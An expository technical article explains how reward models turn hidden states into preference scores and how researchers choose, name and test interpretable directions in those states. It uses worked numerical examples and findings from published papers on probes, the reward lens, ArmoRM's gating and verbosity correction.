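# Reading Reward-Model Hidden States Along a Direction: How a Direction Is Chosen, Named and Tested

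## What a reward model computes and what it means to read a direction

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, a score meant to predict which replies people would prefer. Chatbot developers use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a text-generating model, called the policy, writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy itself unchanged.

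Both uses amplify whatever the score responds to, but we can't tell what that is from the score alone. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer about what mitochondria do and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. The difference may be due to correctness, brevity or both. To find out, researchers examine the vector of numbers from which the model computes its score. They pick a direction in the space of such vectors, give it a name like "length" or "hedging", and measure how far each reply's vector extends along it.

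### From language model to reward model

Nearly all reward models begin as language models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide a language model into a backbone and an unembedding matrix. The backbone, usually a transformer, turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a vector, the hidden state h. The unembedding matrix turns h into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. To build a reward model, developers take the matrix off and put a single row of weights in its place:

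score = w_r · h + b

Here w_r is the reward-head vector, b is a constant, and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The hidden state comes from the last token, often a special end-of-text token, because a model that runs through text from left to right has processed the whole prompt and reply only at that point.

The head is tiny compared with the rest of the network. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open-weight model analyzed in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its head has 4,096 weights, while the rest of the network has about eight billion. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a larger reward model with the same design, which adds a linear output to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Most published work on directions, though, is on models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

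Some reward models have no single w_r. ArmoRM has 19 outputs for different objectives and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. An implicit reward model has no reward head. Its score is a constant times the log ratio of the reply's probability under the trained language model to its probability under a reference model.

### What training on pairs fixes, and what it leaves open

The training data consist of prompts with two replies each, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A)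 then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The score difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers A. A difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 to 0.73, and a difference of 3 to 0.95.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

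The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.05 when the chosen reply leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The strongest corrections therefore come from pairs where the model scores the rejected reply well above the chosen one. These corrections change the head and typically the backbone too, so preference training can alter both which parts of h affect the score and what h contains.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and calls the result a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". The reason is plain once the head goes into the formula:

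r_A − r_B = w_r · (h_A − h_B)

The constant b drops out, so the loss does not constrain it. Any other term that both replies share drops out too. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) adds to every score an arbitrary amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. This does not change any comparison between two replies to the same prompt, or any best-of-N choice. So a reply that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 2 on another.

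In trained models, however, these prompt-level offsets carry some information about how replies to different prompts compare, although the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored a pool of replies to many prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and kept the top 30 percent. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of other replies to the same prompt and selected again. The selected replies were worse the second time for all six open reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4.

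Researchers studying a direction should therefore compare replies to the same prompt. A reading that follows the prompt's topic but barely differs between two replies may correlate well with the raw scores over a whole dataset, but it does not determine which reply the model prefers.

### Hidden states, directions and readings

A transformer builds h layer by layer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. There is therefore a hidden state after every layer. The last one matters most here, and a normalisation step rescales it before it reaches the head. Because the head is linear, one can also split the score into a share for each component, a form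 of attribution that involves no intervention.

There is little reason to expect each coordinate of the hidden state to stand for something. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. They therefore describe the residual stream as having no "privileged basis". Researchers work with directions because there is no more reason to expect meaning in a single coordinate than in any mixture of coordinates.

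A direction d is a vector of length 1. The reading of a hidden state h along d is the dot product h · d, which measures how far h extends along d and is negative if h points the other way. Taking a reading does not change the model. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction) and is used to compare directions. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. With 4,096 coordinates, its typical size is about 1/64, or 0.016.

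Reading a property like length or politeness along a direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis. The working version in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) is that a given property has a direction along which the reading rises or falls steadily with how much of the property is present. This is not true of every property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

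The survey also describes a case in which the choice of property greatly affected the result. Researchers tried to read the board from the hidden states of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear readings of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 99 percent when the researchers used the same model and board positions but asked whether the stone was "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the property and dataset. This seems right, and it applies to reward models as much as to other models.

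### A worked example

Take a reward model whose hidden state has three coordinates instead of 4,096. Two replies to the same prompt give the states h_A = (2, 1, 0) and h_B = (1, 1, 3). The reward-head vector is w_r = (1, −1, 0), and b is 0. Then

score of A = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 1

score of B = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 0 = 0

A's score is higher by 1, so the model prefers A with probability 0.73. The states differ by h_A − h_B = (1, 0, −3). They differ most in the third coordinate, which does not affect the score.

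Four directions behave differently in this small model. The last column gives the change in score from adding each direction to the hidden state.

| Direction | Reading of A | Reading of B | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | +0.71 |

Suppose the third coordinate tracks how many times a reply hedges. Its reading then separates A from B perfectly, and a researcher might announce a "hedging direction" in the reward model. There is one, in the sense that the hidden state contains the information. But B could hedge thirty times, with a third coordinate of 30, and its score would still be 0. (This holds for the state that the head receives. Before the normalisation step, a huge value in one coordinate would shrink the others and so move the score indirectly.)

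The second coordinate, by contrast, has a weight of −1 in the score, but both replies have the same value on it, so it doesn't affect which reply the model prefers.

Adding the fourth direction to either state raises the score, even though its reading is twice as high for B, the losing reply. The direction mixes a coordinate that raises the score with one that has no effect on it, and in this pair the coordinate with no effect dominates the reading. Someone who saw only the readings would wrongly guess that the model penalises whatever the direction stands for.

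### Encoded and used

A hidden state encodes a property if the property can be read from it, and the reward model uses that property if changing it in the state changes the score. Interpretability researchers have drawn this distinction for years, mostly for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that high accuracy from a probe, a classifier fitted to hidden states, shows that a property is decodable but not that the model depends on it. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing the information that probes found and observing how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the task.

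A probe's success on a state can overstate or understate how much that state affects the model's output. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could recover the count from some final-layer states even though replacing those states no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing states flipped the answer even where probes recovered little. The gap between what a direction reveals and what it controls also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied directions for relations that link a word to its broader category. In two Llama models, the directions revealed the relation and had a fair amount of control over the next word. In Qwen3 14B, they often revealed it reasonably well but had little control.

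A reward model probably encodes much that its score does not use, because its backbone comes from a language model that had to represent many things to predict text. Huo and colleagues froze a range of models and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden state to recognise six properties, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. The classifiers averaged 79.6 percent accuracy on a reward model that its developers had built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with large-scale preference data, and 75.2 percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. Most of what the classifiers could read did not depend on that preference training, so being able to read a property from a reward model is weak evidence that the score depends on it. Accuracy changed most for harmlessness, rising from 80.4 to 90.9 percent, and in this case it is at least plausible that preference training strengthened a representation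 the score depends on.

The same paper shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses. For each property, Huo and colleagues compute typical hidden states and measure how close a new reply's state is to them. They take closeness as a sign that the score relies on that property. This does not follow, because a reply such as B in the worked example may be very close to the typical hedging reply because of a coordinate with zero weight. Their method was still useful in training a policy. Discarding replies far from all the typical states raised the policy's win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 percent, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 percent. This is evidence that distance helps identify unreliable scores, not that closeness shows which property a score relies on.

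Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, give more direct evidence that the hidden state holds useful information about a reply's quality that the score omits. During RLHF, they smoothed each reply's score towards the scores of replies with similar reward-model hidden states. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 51.5 to 57.8 percent. The gain disappeared when they judged similarity by the scores alone, and results fell below those of ordinary training when they shuffled the hidden states among the replies. However, in three reward models, the distance between two states correlated with the gap between their scores at 0.71 to 0.87, so state and score are far from independent.

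At the last layer, adding d to the hidden state changes the score by w_r · d, so this dot product shows whether the direction is used. It is not enough at earlier layers, because the layers that follow are nonlinear and can carry information from a direction perpendicular to w_r into one that affects the score. Only experiments that alter the hidden state and rerun the rest of the model can show whether a direction at an earlier layer is used.

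### Where a direction gets its name

This arithmetic doesn't determine what a direction should be called. A name can come from three sources, the first of which is the model's construction. The reward-head vector is the direction that produces the score, and Nadaf notes that it is "fixed by construction rather than chosen". The name is reliable, but it doesn't explain what makes a reply score high.

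More often the name comes from labelled examples. A researcher collects replies that hedge and replies that do not, finds a direction that separates the two groups, and calls it hedging. Nadaf's software includes such contrasts for confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness. The name may be wrong if the groups also differ in another way. For example, if the hedging replies are also longer, the direction may track length.

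In the remaining method, an algorithm first finds directions without labels. Someone then names each direction by inspecting the texts with the highest readings along it and deciding what they have in common. Researchers used this method to find a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small language model and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

Two directions with the same name may not represent the same property. Lee and colleagues point to two studies that both report linear representations of gender. One was about pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", while the other was about gender bias in whole sentences, such as one about asking a nurse a question.

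## The reward head's own weight vector

The meaning of the reward-head vector w_r doesn't depend on labelled examples or on anyone's reading of a few texts, so Nadaf bases a toolkit for reward models on it. The vector's simplest use is to find which parts of the network produce the score.

### Splitting the score among the layers

Each transformer layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms the information at the current token. Both add a vector to the residual stream. Let e be the last token's initial embedding, and let a_ℓ and m_ℓ be the vectors that the attention and MLP sublayers of layer ℓ add at that token. Leaving the final normalisation aside for now, a model with 32 layers has the final state

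h = e + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_31 + m_31)

The dot product of w_r with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

score = w_r · e + Σ (w_r · a_ℓ + w_r · m_ℓ) + b

The score is now the sum of a constant and 65 terms, one for the embedding and one for each of the 64 sublayers. Splitting the score this way is called component attribution. The gap between the scores of two replies to the same prompt can be split in the same way, by subtracting the rejected reply's terms from the preferred reply's. The constant cancels, and the embedding term usually does too, because both replies end in the same special token.

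The reward lens uses the same terms but stops partway. It projects the hidden state after layer ℓ onto w_r:

lens_ℓ = w_r · h_ℓ + b

The logit lens, an older tool for language models, applies the unembedding matrix to middle-layer states to get a next-token prediction. The reward lens instead applies the reward head's weight vector, w_r, which gives a single number.

Suppose a model has two layers, and its four sublayers contribute, in order, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 to the gap between two replies. The lens shows a gap of 0.1 after the first layer and 2.0 after the second. As the example suggests, the lens is a running total of the attribution terms. Finding that the gap appears late is therefore nearly the same as finding that late components contribute most of it.

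### Results from two reward models

Nadaf applied both tools to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and to ArmoRM, which also has eight billion parameters and 32 layers. Each model was tested on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts with a better and a worse reply. There were 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For every pair, Nadaf recorded the first layer at which the lens showed at least half of the final gap, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth, and the mean size of the final gap in each model's own units.

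| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half of the gap typically appears only around the 29th of the 32 layers, whatever the pairs are about. In ArmoRM, it appears earlier and at depths that vary widely from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's design, which combines many outputs. The size of the final gap could also explain it, because ArmoRM's depths rise exactly in step with its final gaps, from correctness (gap 0.02, depth 0.64) to safety (gap 0.10, depth 0.78). If small, irrelevant differences between two replies are present from the early layers on, they will often exceed half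 of a tiny final gap but rarely half of a large one. Both explanations may be partly right, but the ArmoRM depths are weak evidence about where that model forms a preference.

Nadaf also compared the two models' lens curves on one representative pair for each of three properties and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. These are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two curves that start near zero and climb towards a final gap will correlate.

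The attribution results are more uniform. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to each pair's gap. In both models, the last MLP was on the list for at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. A given component would be on about 31 of the 200 lists by chance. In Skywork, the two next most frequent components were also late MLPs, each on at least 186 lists. In ArmoRM, the second most frequent components were on only 139 to 152 lists, and for safety that component was the MLP of layer 12, far from the output.

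On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units to the gap. These are shares of a sum and don't measure the effect of changing a component. When Nadaf replaced the outputs of these MLPs, the score hardly changed.

Attribution also gave little information about which property the pairs were about. Nadaf compared the lists of top contributors for the four kinds of pairs. In Skywork, any two lists shared at least nine of their ten components, so a researcher couldn't tell from a list alone whether the pairs were about safety or verbosity. In ArmoRM, two lists shared six to eight components.

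### What the projection misses at middle layers

The meaning of w_r is guaranteed only at the last layer, because training fitted the vector there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes the same weakness in the logit lens, which assumes that a middle-layer state is already in the output layer's input format.

This assumption fails in several language models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens often returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M. They also found that the covariance between hidden-state coordinates drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one.

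Their remedy, the tuned lens, first transforms each middle-layer state with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector c_ℓ, both fitted to make the resulting prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens gave them much earlier. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model settles on its prediction late. The depth of 0.90 in Skywork could be misleading in the same way.

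For a reward model, the translation takes a simple form:

w_r · (A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ) = (A_ℓᵀ w_r) · h_ℓ + constant

Translating the state and then applying w_r is the same as reading the untranslated state along a different direction. A tuned reward lens therefore needs only one new direction per layer, which a researcher can find by fitting a linear prediction of the final score from h_ℓ. Because this direction is fitted rather than taken from the model's own weights, it is a probe, and it is subject to the same uncertainty as other probes about what it picks up.

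*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for a language model's preferences already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, but the direction of the best probe did not stabilize until about layer 26. Applying the late direction to the early layers would have missed much of the information there. The reward lens alone can't show whether the same is true of Skywork, because a small gap at a middle layer may mean that the preference is absent or that it lies along another direction.

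### Normalisation

The final normalisation causes a separate problem. In Llama models, this step divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates, s(h), and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight. One can fold the fixed weights into w_r, but not the division, because s(h) depends on what every component has added to the state.

If the state is (2, 0), w_r = (1, 0) and b = 0, the root mean square is √((4 + 0)/2) = 1.41 and the score is 2/1.41 = 1.41. If another component then adds (0, 2), its attribution is zero because that vector is perpendicular to w_r. But it raises the root mean square to 2, which lowers the score to 1.

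Dividing every term by a reply's s(h) keeps the split exact for that reply. But two replies have different divisors, so part of the gap between them may come from the divisor rather than from any particular component. Nadaf's lens skips the normalisation at middle layers. Nadaf reports that applying it at every layer barely changes the depths in the table, which suggests that the mismatch between coordinates is the more serious of the two problems for the lens.

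Neither problem affects the last layer, where the reading is exact. But even there, w_r measures only how much a state is rewarded, not why. In Skywork, w_r overlaps with directions for agreement, verbosity and four other properties. Nadaf recommends the lens and attribution for exploration, and patching to check any important claim.

### A direction that depends on the prompt

Building a reward model with named outputs is one way to find out why a reply scores well. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built one called ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an ordinary Llama-3 8B reward model, which gives a single score, and fitted 19 linear outputs on its last hidden state. Each output predicts one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety or code readability, from one of eight datasets.

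The weight vector of output k, w_k, is the direction that best predicts a particular set of ratings. Its name is accurate only to the extent that those ratings measure the named quality. For example, two of the outputs are named "helpfulness", and the developers deliberately kept them separate. About 200 people in the United States rated the replies for the first, and GPT-4 rated those for the second using a different rubric.

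To get from 19 numbers to one score, ArmoRM uses a gate, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights g_k(x) that add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs. The score is the weighted sum of the outputs, which makes the effective direction

w(x) = Σ g_k(x) w_k

Because the gate weights depend on the prompt, the same difference between two replies' hidden states can favor either reply. Suppose the two outputs are helpfulness, with w_1 = (1, 0), and safety, with w_2 = (0, 1), and reply A's hidden state minus reply B's is (1, −1). Reply A scores 0.8 higher than B on a prompt with gate weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.6 lower on a prompt with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A plain average of the two vectors would score the replies equally on both prompts.

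The actual model has one more step. Most of the 19 outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, and since the gate weights can't be negative, the score would have inherited this bias. The developers therefore subtracted from each output a multiple λ_k of the verbosity output, choosing λ_k so that the correlation with verbosity became zero on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With this correction, the effective direction is

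w(x) = Σ g_k(x) (w_k − λ_k w_verbosity)

The model card from RLHFlow, the group that released ArmoRM, gives the final coefficients for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest is 0.199, for code complexity, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. The next largest in magnitude are −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. The gate's training rewarded any mixture of outputs that predicted which reply people chose, whether or not the mixture made sense given the outputs' names, so a large coefficient on "code complexity" doesn't show that the model is judging code.

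The example also shows how rough an approximation the plain average is. Nadaf's results for ArmoRM use the mean of the 19 vectors, which gives every output a coefficient of 1/19, or 0.053. For the synonyms prompt, this makes verbosity's coefficient positive, when the real one is negative and twice as large in magnitude. Nadaf acknowledges this and warns that no single direction can represent the gate.

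When comparing replies to one prompt, it is better to compute w(x) and use it exactly as one would use w_r. Both replies share the same w(x) because the gate depends only on the prompt. The lens and the attribution terms then describe the model's actual score, one prompt at a time.

### Perpendicular vectors, correlated scores

With several named outputs, it is tempting to check whether they measure different things by computing the cosines of their vectors. This doesn't work, because the cosine takes no account of how hidden states vary in practice. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden state over some set of replies, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The covariance of two outputs is then

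cov(w_i · h, w_j · h) = w_iᵀ Σ w_j

The weight vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their outputs can still be correlated. Output 1 is the first coordinate of the hidden state and output 2 is the second, so if the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the outputs do too. We should expect correlations like this in real hidden states because good replies tend to be accurate, clear and complete at the same time.

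Two outputs can also be uncorrelated when their weight vectors are not orthogonal, and ArmoRM's verbosity correction relies on this. Let output 1 be verbosity and output 2 be helpfulness, with the same correlation of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times the verbosity vector from the helpfulness vector gives (−0.9, 1). The new output's covariance with verbosity is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, but its vector has a cosine of −0.67 with the verbosity vector.

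A correction like this is valid only for the data that supplied Σ. If the two coordinates correlate at just 0.5 on some other set of prompts, the corrected output correlates with verbosity at about −0.42, and the model penalises length there. (ArmoRM's developers used rank correlations, for which the arithmetic is less tidy, but the same problem arises.)

*ODIN (2024)* offers some experimental evidence on this point. Its reward model, based on Vicuna-7B, has one output for quality and one for length, and policy training uses only the quality output. One training penalty pushes the correlation between the quality output and length towards zero, and another pushes the two outputs' weight vectors towards being perpendicular. Nearly all of the effect came from the correlation penalty, which lowered a rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to −0.04. Adding the perpendicularity penalty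 brought it to 0.008.

The model still preferred longer replies within pairs, even with zero correlation with length over the whole dataset. With both penalties, it was right on 82.4 percent of test pairs in which people had chosen the longer reply and on 45.4 percent of the others. People chose the longer reply in 66 percent of pairs, so by calculation the model preferred it in about 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model. This is probably because the penalty compares replies to different prompts, while the accuracy figures compare replies to the same prompt.

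Correlated outputs can also be an advantage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained an ordinary score r_s and a set of attribute outputs, with average r_m, on one shared hidden state. They proved that after ideal training

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

where c depends on the covariances of the hidden states. The main assumption is that chosen replies have, on average, at least as high a total on the attributes as rejected ones. No assumption about the angles between the weight vectors is necessary. The result guarantees only a floor, and if ε is large, a reply with a high score may still do poorly on the attributes. In practice, with a model of two billion parameters, selecting or training on r_s alone worked about as well as using both kinds of output together.

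### Whether labelled outputs measure what they name

The most direct published test is in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as ordinary reward models, froze them, and fitted five linear outputs to ratings by two language models. The outputs predict ratings for accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score is their unweighted average. The outputs use states from six layers, so their directions lie in a larger space than w_r does.

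To test the names, a language model made each of 200 good replies worse in five separate ways, one for each output, and human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. If an output's name is accurate, that output should fall more than the other four when an edit targets it. This happened for all five outputs in the 4B model.

| Edit | Mean fall in the matching output | Replies for which it fell |
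|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100.0% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity | 0.174 | 100.0% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues call the outputs "causally faithful" on this basis, which seems too strong. The edits that damaged clarity lowered the clarity output by 0.929, but they also lowered the compliance output by 0.858, more than the 0.633 drop caused by edits that targeted compliance itself. The clarity edits may have been more severe, and some may actually have broken the user's instructions. Still, a low compliance score doesn't show that the reply ignored the request, because muddled writing also lowers the score.

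The test shows which output falls most after a given edit. To interpret a score, one instead needs to know which edit lowers a given output most, and this requires edits of equal severity. The small fall of 0.153 for accuracy is also a concern, since most users of such a score would probably want to catch factual errors.

A second analysis gives the names firmer support. On 1,200 other replies, the researchers removed from each output, and from each set of ratings, the part that was predictable from the average of the other four. The remainder of each output correlated with the remainder of its own ratings at 0.59 to 0.79, and more strongly than with that of any other set. So each output contains information specific to the property it is named for, at least as the two language models rated that property.

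The five weight vectors still have much in common. Their differences became clear only after the researchers removed a shared direction from them. When the researchers replaced the five outputs with a single output fitted to the average rating, mean accuracy on four benchmarks fell only from 66.0 to 65.9 percent in the 4B model and from 68.1 to 67.0 percent in the 8B model.

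## Directions from labelled examples: mean differences and probes

ArmoRM and Multi-Head ProbeRM have named outputs because their developers fitted those outputs to ratings. Most reward models have only w_r, so a researcher who wants a direction for hedging or verbosity has to get it from labelled examples. The researcher usually writes pairs of replies that differ in one property, records the hidden state of each reply, computes a direction from the two groups of states, and checks it on examples not used to compute it.

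### From pairs to a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied this procedure to five reward models. In their hedging pairs, both replies give the same answer to a question, but one begins with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their verbosity pairs, one reply is a language model's correct solution to a school maths problem, and the other is a longer version by the same model. The solutions average 171 words and the longer versions 477. Researchers can also collect pairs in which the reward model scored the worse reply higher.

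For each reply, Fein and colleagues recorded the last-layer hidden state at the last token, which is the vector the reward head receives. The last layer is a sensible default, since it gave the best results when Huo and colleagues fitted classifiers to four layers of two reward models. Both replies should end in the same token, or the direction may partly reflect which token came last.

Let μ₁ be the average state of the replies with the property and μ₀ the average state of those without it. The mean difference is

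Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

and dividing it by its length gives a direction. When the replies come in pairs, Δμ is also the average of the differences within pairs. Whatever the two replies contribute equally to their states, such as the topic of the prompt, therefore cancels.

Small errors in thousands of coordinates add up, so estimating the mean difference may take many examples. Suppose the squared length of the true difference is 1 percent of the total variance within each group. With 100 unpaired replies in each group, the squared length of the error is about 2 percent of that variance, and the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true one. With 2,000 in each group, the cosine is 0.95. Pairing usually reduces the error, which then depends only on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. A quick check is to compute the direction from each half of the pairs and take the cosine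 between the two results.

The last step is to take readings on held-out examples. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random example with the property has a higher reading than a random example without it. It is 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one. Success on the original examples means little if there are fewer examples than coordinates, because some direction will then separate the examples perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one.

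### The mean difference and the discriminant

The mean difference takes no account of how widely the states spread within each group. If it runs along coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, the readings of the two groups will overlap. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this. Let Σ_W be the covariance matrix of the states within the groups, averaged over both. The discriminant is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

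Fisher's linear discriminant is the direction whose readings have the largest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. If the states in each group are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

Take a state with two coordinates, where Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ_W = diag(4, 0.25). Both coordinates rise by 1 when the property is present, but within each group the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of only 0.25. The discriminant is (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4), which consists almost entirely of the second coordinate. Its cosine with Δμ is

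4.25 / (1.414 × 4.008) = 0.75

For Gaussian groups, the AUROC of a direction w is

Φ(w · Δμ / √(2 wᵀ Σ_W w))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives Φ(2/2.92) = 0.75 along the mean difference and Φ(4.25/2.92) = 0.93 along the discriminant.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and a dataset with fewer examples than coordinates gives a Σ_W that has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this problem with a regularised family of directions:

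w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A very large λ outweighs the covariance, so w_λ points almost along the mean difference. As λ shrinks towards zero, w_λ approaches the discriminant if Σ_W has an inverse. If it has none, w_λ approaches the part of Δμ along which the fitting examples don't vary within their groups. The reading then separates those examples perfectly but may fail on others. A useful intermediate value is τ, the average variance per coordinate within the groups, which is 2.125 in the example.

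| Direction | Proportional to | Cosine with Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| λ = τ | (0.16, 0.42) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Discriminant | (0.25, 4) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested this family on truthfulness and sentiment in three ordinary language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, the reading separated held-out texts best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 along the mean difference. The cosine between the two kinds of direction was 0.25 to 0.46, so they were much further apart than in the example. Directions nearer the mean difference worked better for steering. The numbers may be different in reward models.

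Many published probes come from logistic regression, which finds the w and c for which sigmoid(w · h + c) best predicts the label. With unlimited data and Gaussian groups of equal covariance, it gives the same direction as the discriminant. With few examples, the direction depends on the penalty for large weights. A very light penalty gives the direction with the widest gap between the groups, while a heavy one pushes the probe towards the mean difference, as a large λ does. Two papers that both report a logistic probe for hedging may therefore use quite different directions.

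### Filters and patterns

The discriminant is better for detecting a property, but it isn't a better estimate of how the property changes the hidden state. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguished a filter, a set of weights that extracts a signal from a recording, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

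Their simplest example carries over to reward models. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is hedging plus length, and the second is length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives hedging, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because more hedging changes only the first coordinate. The −1 in the filter cancels length and doesn't mean that hedging lowers the second coordinate. Statisticians call a coordinate like the second one a suppressor variable. In general, as *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out, the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the interference they must cancel.

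Confusing the filter with the pattern can lead to a false conclusion about the score. Suppose w_r = (0, 1), so that this reward model rewards only length. The dot product of w_r with the filter is −1, which wrongly suggests that the model penalises hedging. The dot product with the pattern is 0, which is correct because hedging does not affect the score.

Haufe and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. For a single filter w, the pattern is

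a ∝ Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the state over all examples. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the filter's reading. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, the filter and the pattern have the same direction, but this is unlikely in a real hidden state.

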